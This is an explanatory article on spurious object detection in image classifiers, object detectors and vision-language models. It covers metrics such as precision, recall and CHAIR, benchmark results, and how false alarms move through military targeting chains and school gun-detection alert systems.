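# Spurious object detection in image models and its consequences for military and police targeting

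## What a spurious detection is and how it reaches a decision

On 20 October 2025, a gun-detection camera system flagged a student with a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and police officers drew their weapons on him, The Banner reported.

A spurious detection is a model output indicating that an object is present in an image when it is absent. The error occurs in image classifiers, which assign a whole picture to a category; object detectors, which draw boxes around things and give each box a class and a score; and vision-language models (VLMs), which take pictures and text and produce text. VLM researchers call it object hallucination, a term that *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses for objects that a caption mentions and the image lacks. The error does little harm in a photo album, but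 it matters when the output starts a chain of decisions that can end in a military strike or an armed police response. Armed forces and school districts both now use image models in this way.

### From pixels to a claim

All of these models receive an image as a grid of numbers. A classifier passes the grid through many layers of arithmetic, and the last layer outputs one raw score for each class on a fixed list. A formula called the softmax then turns the raw scores into shares that add up to 100%. The share of class k is exp(z_k) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes, where z is the raw score. If the classes are tractor, lorry and tank, and an image's raw scores are 2, 1 and 0, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. A bare field that resembles none of the three might score −6, −7 and −8, but its shares would be exactly the same because they depend only on the differences between the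 scores. This kind of classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its designers included that as a class. Other classifiers score each class separately between 0 and 1, so all the scores can be low at once.

An object detector has to find objects as well as name them. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson et al., 2025) describes a current example from Meta. The user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model converts the picture and the phrase into numbers and compares them. Each of the model's "object queries", which are in effect slots for candidate objects, then produces a box and a score for how well the box's contents match the phrase. The system reports only candidates that score above a threshold. Someone chooses that threshold, so the same network can report few objects or many. When evaluating the model, *SAM 3* counts only predictions above 0.5, to mimic practical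 use. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) used a threshold of 0.10 to get as many candidates as possible for an analysis of errors.

SAM 3 scores whether an object is present separately from where it is. Each slot deals with a small region, but whether an object is present often depends on the rest of the scene, so Carion and colleagues added a "presence" score for the whole image and multiply each box's score by it. If a patch looks very like a bus (0.9) but the picture probably contains no bus (0.2), the box scores 0.18, well under the threshold. The presence score helped a little. Training on "hard negatives", phrases for absent objects that the model is likely to detect wrongly, helped much more. With thirty of them per image, a correlation between the model's yes-or-no answers on presence and the truth (1 is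 perfect) rose from 0.44 to 0.68. Recognising that an image contains no bus is partly a separate skill from recognising a bus, and a model can have too little training in it.

A detector has more chances to make errors on video than on a single image. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives about 30 frames per second as a typical rate for object detection on a small drone, which is over 100,000 frames an hour. Tracking software links detections from frame to frame, and SAM 3 suppresses a tracked object if the detector confirms it too rarely over a period of time. This removes detections that flicker in and out, but not a shadow that looks like a vehicle in every frame.

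VLMs use a different process again, which *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A visual encoder summarises the picture, a projection module converts the summary into a form that a language model can process, and the language model writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the picture, the question and the words already written, and one of the likelier tokens comes next. If "tractor" is a likely continuation of "Beside the barn stands a", the model may write it. The process is the same for a yes-or-no question about a tractor, except that the answer is a single token. Some general-purpose models can also return boxes on request, but the reader usually gets a fluent sentence that has no location or score and that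 no threshold has filtered.

### Three errors that look alike from outside

Suppose a drone photographs a tractor towing an irrigation pipe along a farm track. If a model draws a box around the shadow of a hedge and labels it "rocket launcher", that is a spurious detection, because the box contains no object. If the model puts that label on the tractor and its pipe, that is a misclassification, because it has found a real object but given it the wrong class. If the model correctly reports a tractor, but an analyst or other software lists the farmer's tractor as an armed group's supply vehicle, that is a status error, because the analyst or software has misjudged the military or criminal significance of a correctly identified object.

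The distinction matters because different checks catch each kind of error. A person who looks at the picture has a good chance of noticing that the shadow is a shadow. Telling a pipe from a launch tube may take a sharper image or another angle. The image can't show who owns the tractor, however closely someone examines it. The missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the US-Iran war seems to have been a status error. Military Times cites former military officials who blame outdated, human-curated data about the site, which was once inside a military compound. Even a perfect object detector would not have caught this error, because it would have correctly reported a building there.

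The line between spurious detection and misclassification is less firm than the tractor example suggests. The standard tool for sorting a detector's mistakes is *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), which measures how far a wrong box overlaps the objects that human annotators marked in the image. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A wrong box is a "classification error" if it overlaps an object of another class by at least 0.5, and a "background error" if it overlaps every marked object by 0.1 or less. Adeniji et al. describe a background error as a detection where no real object exists, but *What's in the Black Box?* (2022) defines it more carefully as a box that overlaps no object *from any target class*. Annotators mark only the classes on the detector's list, so if "gun" is the only class, a crisp bag flagged as a gun counts as a background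 error, just as if the student's hand had been empty. If "bag" were added to the list, the same mistake would become a classification error.

Most field reports do not distinguish between misclassifications and spurious detections. *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, by Jacobs, describes a plain misclassification, in which a system in a middle school mistook a clarinet for a gun. The Kenwood case is less clear. A spokesman for Omnilert, the company behind the software, blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way the student held it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*. On that account, the system gave a real object the wrong label. Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded instead, in a report that The Banner quotes, that the system had not flagged the bag as such and that the perceived threat rested on "the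 student's hand movement, including its position and angle". On that account, the gun was closer to a spurious detection, based on a posture and an unidentified item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers. The sections below name the error when a source supports one in particular, and otherwise use the term "false alarm".

### Four measures

Suppose that 10 of 100 drone images show a tank, and that a model reports a tank in 17 of the 100.

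| | Model reports a tank | Model reports none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank present | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Tank absent | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Suppose a model checks 100 images, 10 of which contain a tank, and reports a tank in 8 of those 10 and in 9 of the 90 empty ones. Recall, the share of objects present that the model reports, is 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate, the share of cases without the object in which the model reports one, is 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision, the share of reported detections that are correct, is 8 of 17, or 47%. A vendor could truthfully say that this model finds four tanks in five and errs on only one empty image in ten, even though more than half of its detections are wrong. Precision is this low because empty images outnumber the others nine to one, and in most real searches the imbalance is far greater.

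Changing the threshold changes all three figures. If the operator raises it, the model might report only 8 tanks, 6 of them real. Precision rises to 75% and the false-positive rate drops to about 2%, but recall falls to 60%, so four in ten tanks go unreported. Bolya and colleagues therefore define precision and recall at a given confidence cut-off, and neither figure means much without it. Mathematics alone doesn't determine the threshold, so whoever sets it must decide how many missed guns or tanks to accept to avoid one false alarm.

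Papers on detectors mostly report precision and recall rather than a false-positive rate, because that rate requires a count of the cases where the model rightly reported nothing. Such cases are easy to count for whole images but impossible to count for boxes, since there is no limit to the places where a detector could have drawn a box and did not. The "false positives" in these papers also include more than spurious detections. Bolya and colleagues, for example, count a second box around the same tank as a false positive, along with a box that fits its tank badly. A raw count of false positives will therefore overstate how often a detector reports things that are not there.

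### From detection to strike

Armed forces organise targeting in different ways, but the path of an image detection runs roughly like this:

1. A drone or satellite takes a picture, and a model attaches a class, a position and a score. Software discards whatever falls below the threshold. At this point the only human judgement in play is that of the person who set the threshold, perhaps months earlier.
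2. A platform merges the detection with other data. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir built, combines satellite imagery, drone feeds, radar and signals intelligence, classifies targets, recommends weapons and generates strike packages, according to Military Times. The outlet also reports that Claude, a language model from Anthropic, ranks targets inside Maven and drafts legal justifications for the strikes.
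3. An analyst compares the label with the picture. This is the best place to stop a spurious detection, because the evidence against it is in the frame.
4. A commander approves or rejects the target, normally with legal advice. If the file now contains a location and a description without the image, the commander can catch the error only by asking to see it.
5. An operator releases the weapon. An operator with live video can still see that the launcher is a shadow and break off. For a missile bound for fixed coordinates there may be nothing left to look at.

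The last step varies widely between weapons. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that the Minab strike was "almost definitely" aimed at given coordinates, though he has no inside knowledge of it. His company's semi-autonomous drones wait for an operator's command before impact, and every other Ukrainian drone maker the outlet interviewed also leaves the final decision to a person.

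The value of the checks between a detection and a decision depends partly on how much time people have for them. Military Times repeats a Washington Post figure of more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. That pace is a reason to ask how long anyone looked at a given picture, but the average does not show this, because many teams work in parallel and prepare some targets long in advance.

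### From detection to armed police

Gun-detection chains are shorter. In the type that Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* describes, software labels each object in a video frame and forwards pictures of apparent guns to a remote operations centre. Staff there validate them, and an alert goes to the police. ZeroEyes (2026), which sells such a system, claims that a valid alert can reach police and school officials within 3 to 5 seconds of detection, a period that has to include the human check. ZeroEyes also told Undark that its reviewers see no live camera feed and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. They therefore judge the picture without having seen what led up to it. ZeroEyes supplied the school in the clarinet case, where this check apparently failed.

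Omnilert's chain has more stages. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that an alert that meets a set threshold goes to the company's monitoring staff, then to school security staff, and school officials decide whether to involve the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff validate or cancel each alert and notify the police only if they validate it. On paper, a false alarm has to pass at least two human reviews. But principals and other staff receive the same alerts "for awareness purposes", so an alert can reach the police without being validated. At Kenwood, the safety staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes, but it still reached the police because the principal reported it.

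Uncertainty can also be lost as an alert is passed on. The students' lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, which leaves a one in ten chance of no gun even if the figure is accurate. The first officer to arrive was responding, in the school system's words, to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". The officers were the last people able to stop the error. WMAR reported that several of them looked at the alert picture and concluded that the object looked more like a bag, but by then they had detained the student.

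### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven and the school systems are decision-support systems, which inform people but leave the decision to use force to a person. "Autonomous weapon" usually means a weapon that selects and engages targets itself once someone has activated it. Weapons such as Matviyuk's fall between the two, because software does part of the targeting and the operator commands the impact. Matviyuk told Military Times that his company wants to rely on the operator less and less.

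With decision support, at least one person has a chance to reject a spurious detection after the model produces it, though that person may have to decide quickly. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon can limit the area, the duration, the classes of target and the threshold, but must do so before the model detects anything. If the model then falsely detects a rocket launcher in the shadow of a hedge, no one is left to check the image, unless the designers have built in a way to call the weapon off.

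## Tests of image classifiers and object detectors

An image model learns from labelled pictures, but the labels do not mark which part of each picture matters. If nearly every training photograph of a fishing boat also shows water, the model learns to treat water as evidence of a boat. Researchers test for this by showing the model pictures of water without boats. They also test models on pictures of things outside the model's list of classes. Recent models still produce spurious detections in both kinds of test.

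### How training creates spurious features

During training, software shows the model a picture and uses the probability p that the model assigns to the correct label to compute a penalty called the loss. For classifiers, the loss is usually −log p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. The software then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers the loss. Using any cue that helps predict the label lowers the loss, so training reinforces the use of backgrounds and of other objects that often appear alongside the labeled object, just as it reinforces the use of the object itself.

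In a classifier's last layer, the raw score for class k is a weighted sum, z_k = w_k1·φ_1 + w_k2·φ_2 + … + b_k, in which each φ measures how strongly some visual pattern appears in the picture. When a training picture belongs to class k, each of the class's weights grows in proportion to (1 − p_k)·φ, where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k. The weight on every visible pattern therefore grows, whether the pattern is a beak or a bird feeder. When the picture belongs to another class, the weights shrink in proportion to p_k·φ, but only for patterns visible in that picture. If a feeder never appears without a hummingbird, its weight in the hummingbird score grows with the hummingbird pictures and doesn't shrink with pictures of other classes.

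*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) found that feeders are a spurious cue for hummingbirds in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes that is a standard test for classifiers. A feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training pictures, and part of one in another 15%. A cue can evidently become evidence for an object without appearing in most pictures of it.

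Context is often useful, and people rely on it too, so Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature *harmful* only if it is enough to trigger the class when the object is absent. ImageNet has no competing class for an empty feeder, so classifiers label it "hummingbird". By the convention for detectors described above, the missing class also makes this error a spurious detection. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats. That error is a misclassification because ImageNet has a "fountain" class.

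### Pictures that contain the cue but not the object

Neuhaus and colleagues searched all of ImageNet for harmful cues. They split a classifier's internal features for each class into the patterns that varied most between training pictures. For each leading pattern, they altered a plain grey image, within a limit, to raise the pattern's contribution to the class score as far as possible. If the altered image looked like a bird feeder and the classifier classified it as a hummingbird with high confidence, the feeder was probably a harmful cue. One person judged ten patterns per class, which took about 45 seconds a class and 13 hours in all. A second person then removed doubtful cases, leaving 322 cues across 233 of the 1,000 classes.

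The researchers then searched for real photographs in OpenImages, a public collection of nine million. For each of 100 cues, they gathered 75 pictures in which two people agreed that the cue was present and the object was not. They called these 7,500 pictures "Spurious ImageNet". The cues include graffiti for freight cars, eucalyptus for koalas and American flags for flagpoles. Several photographs show bees on a feeder, which is a cue for hummingbirds, and the classifiers output "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also one of ImageNet's classes.

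Neuhaus and colleagues measure how well a model's scores separate the pictures in Spurious ImageNet from genuine test pictures of the same class. They use the AUC, which for hummingbirds, for example, is the probability that a random picture of a hummingbird gets a higher hummingbird score than a random picture of the cue alone. A perfect model would have an AUC of 1, and guessing would give 0.5. The dataset can't provide an ordinary error rate, because a picture was included only if at least two of four selected classifiers had already classified it as the absent object.

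| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC on Spurious ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | larger ImageNet-21k first | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | larger ImageNet-21k first | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B web images first | 88.2% | 0.912 |

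An AUC of 0.85 means that in 15 of 100 such pairs, the picture without the object gets the higher score. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to this weakness. Among the models trained only on the 1,000 classes, ConvNeXt-L beat ViT-B by almost four points on the standard test but did worse on Spurious ImageNet. Its worse result may partly reflect how the pictures were chosen, since a smaller version of ConvNeXt-L was one of the four classifiers used to select them.

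For each class they illustrate, Neuhaus and colleagues examined the 625 top-ranked pictures that one classifier had assigned to it. Between 77 and 179 of these (12% to 29%) did not show the object and also misled three other classifiers. Because the pictures were chosen for their resemblance to the cue, these figures give a rough idea of how common the problem is among pictures with a strong cue, but little information about photographs in general. Four different networks made the same mistake, which suggests that it comes from the training pictures. *DASH*, a project on vision-language models, likewise found that photographs that mislead one model can mislead others.

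Relying on spurious cues can even raise a classifier's score on ordinary tests. ImageNet's test software crops each picture before the classifier processes it, and for classes such as "puck" and "balance beam" the crop often leaves out the object. A classifier that outputs "puck" because of the ice rink is then counted as correct. When Neuhaus and colleagues removed the influence of the spurious cues from one model, its accuracy fell by 0.6 points, and they attribute several of the new errors to pictures in which the crop had left out the object.

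### The tank story and radar clutter

In the usual version of a much-repeated story, the US Army wanted a neural network to find camouflaged tanks among trees. Researchers trained it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it sorted the photographs they had held back from training almost perfectly, but it failed on new pictures. Someone then noticed that the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

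The story's details, including which pictures were sunny, change from one telling to the next, and there is no accompanying dataset or test report to check. It is better treated as a parable than as evidence about a real system. But the mechanism it describes is real. Neuhaus and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from.

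MSTAR, a public set of radar images of military vehicles, is a better-documented military example. A US defence research programme collected the images in the 1990s, and researchers still use them to compare methods of automatic target recognition. Each image shows a vehicle, its radar shadow and "clutter", the echoes from the surrounding ground. The programme imaged many of the vehicles at fixed sites, so the clutter partly reveals which vehicle an image shows. Studies have found that MSTAR classifiers use the clutter to help identify vehicles.

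In the usual test on MSTAR, the test images show the vehicles on much the same ground as the training images, from a slightly different angle, so a classifier can score well even if it relies partly on the ground. A researcher can check for this by blanking out the vehicle and its shadow to see whether the classifier still names the right type, or by pasting the vehicle onto ground from another site to see whether the answer changes. Every image in the standard task contains a vehicle, so reliance on the ground shows up at most as misclassification. In a search over open country, the same reliance could cause the classifier to report a vehicle where there is none.

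### Why an unfamiliar picture still gets a confident label

A softmax classifier's scores always add up to 100% across its classes, even for a picture of a bare field. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common family, can assign nearly all of that total to one class for inputs far from their training data.

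A ReLU is an operation inside a network that leaves positive numbers unchanged (on) and replaces negative ones with zero (off). As long as the pattern of on and off ReLUs stays the same, the network computes each class's score with a single linear formula. There are finitely many patterns, so the space of possible inputs divides into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with its own set of formulas.

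The next step of the proof is to multiply every number in an input x by a growing factor α, which moves the input in a straight line away from the origin. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, the input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the raw score of class k is α·s_k + a_k, where s_k and a_k are constants. If one class has a larger s_k than the rest, its lead grows linearly with α, and the softmax gives it a probability that approaches 100%.

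If two classes have slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and equal constants, the first class's score is 0.2 higher at α = 1, and the softmax gives that class a probability of 55%. The probability rises to 88% at α = 10 and to more than 99.99% at α = 50, even though the input has moved further from anything in the training set. The theorem holds for almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same slopes within a region, and shared slopes are very unlikely in a normally trained network.

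Hein and colleagues say that the theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values have a maximum, so a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely, and one that already contains a fully white pixel cannot be scaled up at all. The theorem does show that these networks have no built-in tendency to become less confident as inputs become stranger. Some other designs have this tendency, such as radial basis function networks, in which each feature fades with distance from a training example. Hein and colleagues prove that the output of such a network approaches an even split between the classes far from the data. For ordinary networks, they propose adding noise images to the training set and penalising confident answers to them.

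For photographs that differ less extremely from the training set, shared backgrounds may matter more than distance. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that training pictures of birds and butterflies often contain branches and flowers, which also appear in pictures of quite different things. They identified regions of training pictures that gave the network little evidence for the correct class, and fine-tuned it to respond less to them. Its response to unfamiliar pictures also fell. This supports the explanation that shared backgrounds matter, but the network's own output determined which regions counted as background, so they may include parts of objects that the network had not learned to use.

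### Object detectors on pictures with none of their classes

Object detectors have an advantage over fixed-list classifiers: their training includes regions without any listed object, so they can treat a region as background and report nothing. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models*, He, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors for self-driving cars do this for unfamiliar objects. They assembled two sets of roughly 1,000 photographs each. One contains objects that resemble the detector's classes without belonging to them, and the other contains less similar objects and backgrounds with no recognisable object. Neither set contains anything on the detector's list, so every box a detector draws is an error.

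Of the three detectors tested, YOLOv10 belongs to a family of fast detectors that process a picture in a single pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, and RT-DETR uses object queries, as SAM 3 does. All three learned their classes from BDD-100K, a collection of street scenes. The table gives the number of false detections before any remedy, after extra training, and after extra training combined with a filter.

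| Detector | Similar objects: original / retrained / with filter | Dissimilar objects: original / retrained / with filter |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | 701 / 133 / 80 | 666 / 85 / 47 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2,576 / 394 / 207 | 1,634 / 242 / 167 |
| RT-DETR | 3,145 / 967 / 525 | 1,220 / 426 / 240 |

The untreated YOLOv10 produced about 0.7 false boxes per picture, and RT-DETR produced three per picture on the similar objects. These are box counts, not false-positive rates, and they depend on each detector's threshold. In many of the errors on similar objects, the detector found a real object but misclassified it. For example, roughly 1,000 photographs of horses produced more than 1,000 boxes labelled "pedestrian".

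Other errors had little to do with any object. Maps made by He and colleagues show which image regions contributed most to detections by a YOLOv10 model trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection with 20 everyday classes that include birds. When the model correctly detected an object, the strongest regions lay mostly on the object. When it reported a bird in a picture without one, they often lay on green, tree-filled backgrounds. The researchers think the model had learned something like an "or" rule, in which either a bird's features or its usual surroundings are enough for a detection. The maps don't prove that the model's response to a region caused the detection, but retraining on pictures with none of the 20 classes reduced both the background response and the false detections, as the researchers' explanation would predict.

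A detector can also have a usable "none of these" score that its software doesn't use. Faster R-CNN computes a probability that each region is background, but the standard procedure discards it and reports the most likely object class. He and colleagues changed the procedure to drop a region whenever background scores highest. On ordinary street scenes, precision rose from 61% to 76%, while recall fell from 72% to 64%. Most of the dropped detections were small, partly hidden, near the edge of the picture or in difficult light, and a few were real objects. Vehicles in drone footage often fit the same description, so a military user would have to weigh the gain in precision against the risk of missing real vehicles.

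### Flaws in the tests themselves

Earlier studies tested detectors on pictures that supposedly contained none of the detectors' classes. He et al. checked 1,852 of these pictures and found that 104 contained at least one. About 13% of the objects that the detectors reported in this set were real, so the earlier tests had counted correct detections of cars as hallucinations. The 13% is an estimate because the check relied on another detector, which had over 500 classes. For their own test sets, the researchers also inspected the pictures by hand.

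The data that researchers use to tune filters has the opposite flaw. A filter scores each detection for strangeness, and researchers usually set its cut-off to keep 95% of detections on pictures that are supposed to contain only familiar objects. He and colleagues estimate that 17% of the street scenes and 9% of the PASCAL VOC pictures used for this step contain unfamiliar objects. If the detector boxes a camel and the filter rightly rejects it, the tuning procedure counts the rejection as a mistake and loosens the cut-off. Unusual examples of familiar classes have a similar effect. When the researchers removed oddly shaped or coloured birds and other outliers from PASCAL VOC, the share of false detections that got past one of the better filters fell from 54% to 45%. Removing unusual examples is less attractive in a military setting, where the user wants to keep detections of damaged or camouflaged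 tanks.

Even with such corrections, filters leave many errors. In *Dream-Box*, Isaac-Medina and Breckon (2025) compared filters for a Faster R-CNN model on 930 photographs chosen to contain none of the model's 20 object classes. A filter based on the detector's highest softmax probability, set to keep 95% of correct detections, also kept 71% of the false ones. The best filter kept 44%, and their own method kept 59%. If the annotations used to choose the photographs were incomplete, some of these "false" detections may be real, as in the older tests that He and colleagues examined, but this is unlikely to account for most of them.

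Detectors also miss many unfamiliar objects. In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) tested a detector whose labels covered only ordinary street objects and counted how many unexpected objects it boxed under any label. It boxed 142 of 557 (about a quarter) in a set of small obstacles on roads, and 445 of 731 (61%) in a more varied set of photographs from the web. Each of those 445 boxes carried a wrong label, because the detector had no correct label for any of the objects. The detector also produced 6,772 other boxes on the web photographs that matched no unexpected object. These cannot all be counted as spurious detections, because they could include correct boxes around ordinary objects such as cars.

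### Detectors prompted with the name of an absent object

Open-vocabulary detectors such as SAM 3 do not have to assign an unfamiliar object to the nearest class on a fixed list, but they can still mislabel it. When an analyst types "rocket launcher", something in the image will always be the best match, even if the image contains no rocket launcher. Only the confidence threshold stops the detector from reporting that match.

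*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) pairs photographs with edited copies that lack an essential part of the pictured object. The test is demanding because everything around the missing part stays in place, so the context still suggests that the part is there. Two open-vocabulary detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE, had to detect the part in the original but not in the copy.

| Detector and threshold | Part present: detector reports it | Part removed: detector still reports it |
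|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, default | 47% | 16% |
| OWLv2, adjusted | 81% | 59% |
| YOLOE, default | 8% | 3% |
| YOLOE, adjusted | 70% | 46% |

At its default setting, YOLOE falsely reports the missing part in only 3% of the edited pictures, but it also finds only 8% of the parts that are present. When the threshold is low enough for either detector to find most of the real parts, it also reports about half of the missing ones. No threshold separates the two groups well. OWLv2 scores an original picture above an edited one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The dataset is small and is intended to show that the problem exists, not to rank models. Parts of objects are also probably harder to detect than whole vehicles, so these rates should not be expected to hold for lorries.

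### When the pictures change

Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures used to train a model and those it processes in use. It can lead to spurious detections in both of the ways described so far. A familiar cue may appear without its usual object, or the model may label something that resembles none of its classes. Distribution shift can also lead to missed objects. In an older experiment that Neuhaus and colleagues cite, a classifier failed to recognise a cow on a beach because there was no grass.

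Viewpoint is one common kind of shift. Ilyas and colleagues trained detectors to find unexpected objects in pictures from vehicle-mounted cameras. One detector's average precision, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, was 87.5 on test pictures with a similar forward view. It was 32.1 on photographs from the web, which had other viewpoints and object sizes. The drop can't be attributed to viewpoint alone, because the web photographs also show dense groups such as flocks of sheep, while the training pictures held at most three unexpected objects. A drone's view from above differs from a street camera's view more than either test set does, which is a good reason to test a drone's detector on drone footage.

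Weather and light change how both the object and its surroundings look. Snow hides the grass or soil that a model may have used as a cue, and a low sun casts long shadows that may resemble vehicles. In the Faster R-CNN results above, difficult light was among the typical conditions of the detections that the background score removed. However, He and colleagues did not vary the light while keeping the scene constant, so their result does not measure how much poor light alone harms detection.

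Changing the sensor changes the pixels even when the scene stays the same. A thermal camera records heat, so a tractor that has just been running may appear brighter than a parked tank. Radar images depend on the angle and wavelength of the beam. The pneumonia detector had a milder version of this problem because it used the source of the pictures as a cue. Military users face the problem whenever they move a model to a new drone or satellite.

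A move to a new region changes many cues at once, including soil, crops, buildings and civilian vehicles. Suppose a detector learned "military lorry" from pictures in which most lorries on dirt tracks were military. In a farming district where everyone drives on dirt tracks, a track would still make the detector more likely to label a lorry as military, although it would no longer help distinguish military lorries from civilian ones. A test in the new region can reveal this problem, but only if it includes plenty of local scenes without military vehicles.

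In one experiment in *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, about 35% of the unfamiliar examples led to hallucinations. A warning that a picture is unfamiliar is therefore a weak indicator of whether a particular detection is false. Spurious detections also occur in familiar pictures, as in the cropped photographs of ice rinks.

### Newer models and larger training sets

The main objection to this evidence is that much of it concerns old or small models, and that better models trained on more data will stop making these errors. Tests by Neuhaus and colleagues give this objection some support. Models first trained on the larger ImageNet-21k did clearly better on Spurious ImageNet, with ConvNeXt-L improving from 0.803 to 0.910. ImageNet-21k has classes for "flag", "bird feeder" and "eucalyptus", so these cues have their own labels during that first stage of training.

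More data did not eliminate the problem, though. "Flagpole" and "bookshop" remained strongly affected, and models pretrained on still larger collections, including two billion web images, scored no better than those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. This would be expected, because a larger collection helps if it contains the cue without the object, but a billion more pictures of flags on flagpoles would only strengthen the association.

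The later results also give the objection little support. RT-DETR, a newer design than Faster R-CNN, produced more false detections on similar objects, though fewer on dissimilar ones. The open-vocabulary detectors in *MissingBench-Verified* were trained on far broader vocabularies than PASCAL VOC's 20 classes, yet often failed to detect that a part was missing.

Targeted training has a much better record than size alone. He and colleagues collected about 2,000 pictures of things that resemble the detector's classes and trained the detector to treat them as background. Together with a filter, this removed about 91% of YOLOv10's false detections on street-scene classes and lowered ordinary accuracy by about one percentage point. The test pictures showed different categories of object from those in the extra training, so the detector had learned more than a list of exceptions. Very little data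 can be enough to reduce a known weakness. Training on 64 pictures of horses cut false detections on other horse pictures by more than 60%, and training on 200 cut them by more than 80%. SAM 3 likewise improved after training on phrases for absent objects.

Ilyas and colleagues had similar success when they added a class for unexpected objects and trained the detector on computer-generated examples placed in street scenes. The share of small road obstacles that the detector put boxes around rose from about 26% to 85%. On the web photographs, the number of boxes that matched no unexpected object fell from 6,772 to 1,222. Performance on ordinary street objects fell by less than two points.

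These remedies make spurious detections less frequent, but a low rate per picture can still produce many of them. Even with all of He and colleagues' improvements, YOLOv10 would draw roughly 5,000 to 9,000 false boxes in an hour of drone video at 30 frames a second, before any tracking, if every frame were as difficult as the test pictures. The true number could be far lower, because real footage contains long stretches of easy ground and nearly identical frames.

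### Applying the results to systems in use

These tests do not give the false-alarm rate of a fielded system. Spurious ImageNet contains only pictures that had already misled classifiers, and the test sets of He and colleagues contain only pictures without listed objects. The images that reach a targeting cell or a school have their own mix of easy and hard scenes. The rate also depends on the operator's threshold, as the results for OWLv2 show. Tracking software, other sensors and human checks can also remove some false detections that a test on single pictures would count.

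The specific cues are even harder to generalize to military detectors than the rates. A detector's weaknesses depend on the images its developers used, and nothing suggests that a military detector confuses bird feeders with hummingbirds. An outsider without access to the model can only guess at likely cues and photograph them. The developers can search for cues much more easily. Neuhaus and colleagues needed only 13 hours of one person's time for a first pass through 1,000 classes. A buyer could reasonably ask a vendor for the results of such a search, and for a test on local scenes that contain the suspected cues but no weapons.

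## Tests of vision-language models on objects that are absent

Researchers test object detectors by counting false boxes, but vision-language models (VLMs) answer in words and need different tests. Researchers either have the model describe a picture and count the objects it mentions that aren't there, or ask about one absent object and count how often the model says yes. A military analyst might use a VLM in either way, by requesting a summary of a drone image or by asking whether it shows a rocket launcher. Many models now rarely report an absent object on the best-known older yes-or-no test, but their error rates rise several-fold when researchers choose the object or the picture more carefully.

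### Invented objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the first standard measure, CHAIR, in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018). Software compares the objects that a caption mentions with the objects that people have recorded for the picture, and computes two fractions:

- CHAIR_i = invented objects mentioned ÷ all objects mentioned
- CHAIR_s = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

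Suppose a model captions a picture of a dog on a bench next to a bicycle as "A dog sits on a bench beside a bicycle and a car". The caption mentions four objects, and the car is invented. If the model's captions for two other pictures each mention three objects that are all present, then CHAIR_i (the share of mentioned objects that are absent) is 1 in 10, and CHAIR_s (the share of captions that mention an absent object) is 1 in 3. Longer captions tend to raise CHAIR_s because every extra object is another chance to make a mistake. A model can lower both figures by mentioning only the most obvious objects, so neither means much without a count of what the model left out.

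CHAIR covers only the 80 everyday classes of COCO, a widely used collection of annotated photographs. COCO has no class for tanks, rifles or launchers, so mentioning a tank that isn't there would not worsen a caption's score. CHAIR is now mostly of historical interest because Rohrbach and colleagues designed it for captions of about a sentence, and current models write paragraphs. Later benchmarks such as THRONE (2024) cover longer free-form answers.

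### Yes-or-no questions

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, a test that avoids the problem of interpreting captions. The tester asks the model questions such as "Is there a car in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. The random version of the test picks any absent class, the popular version picks absent classes that are common in the whole collection, and the adversarial version picks absent classes that often appear with the objects in the picture.

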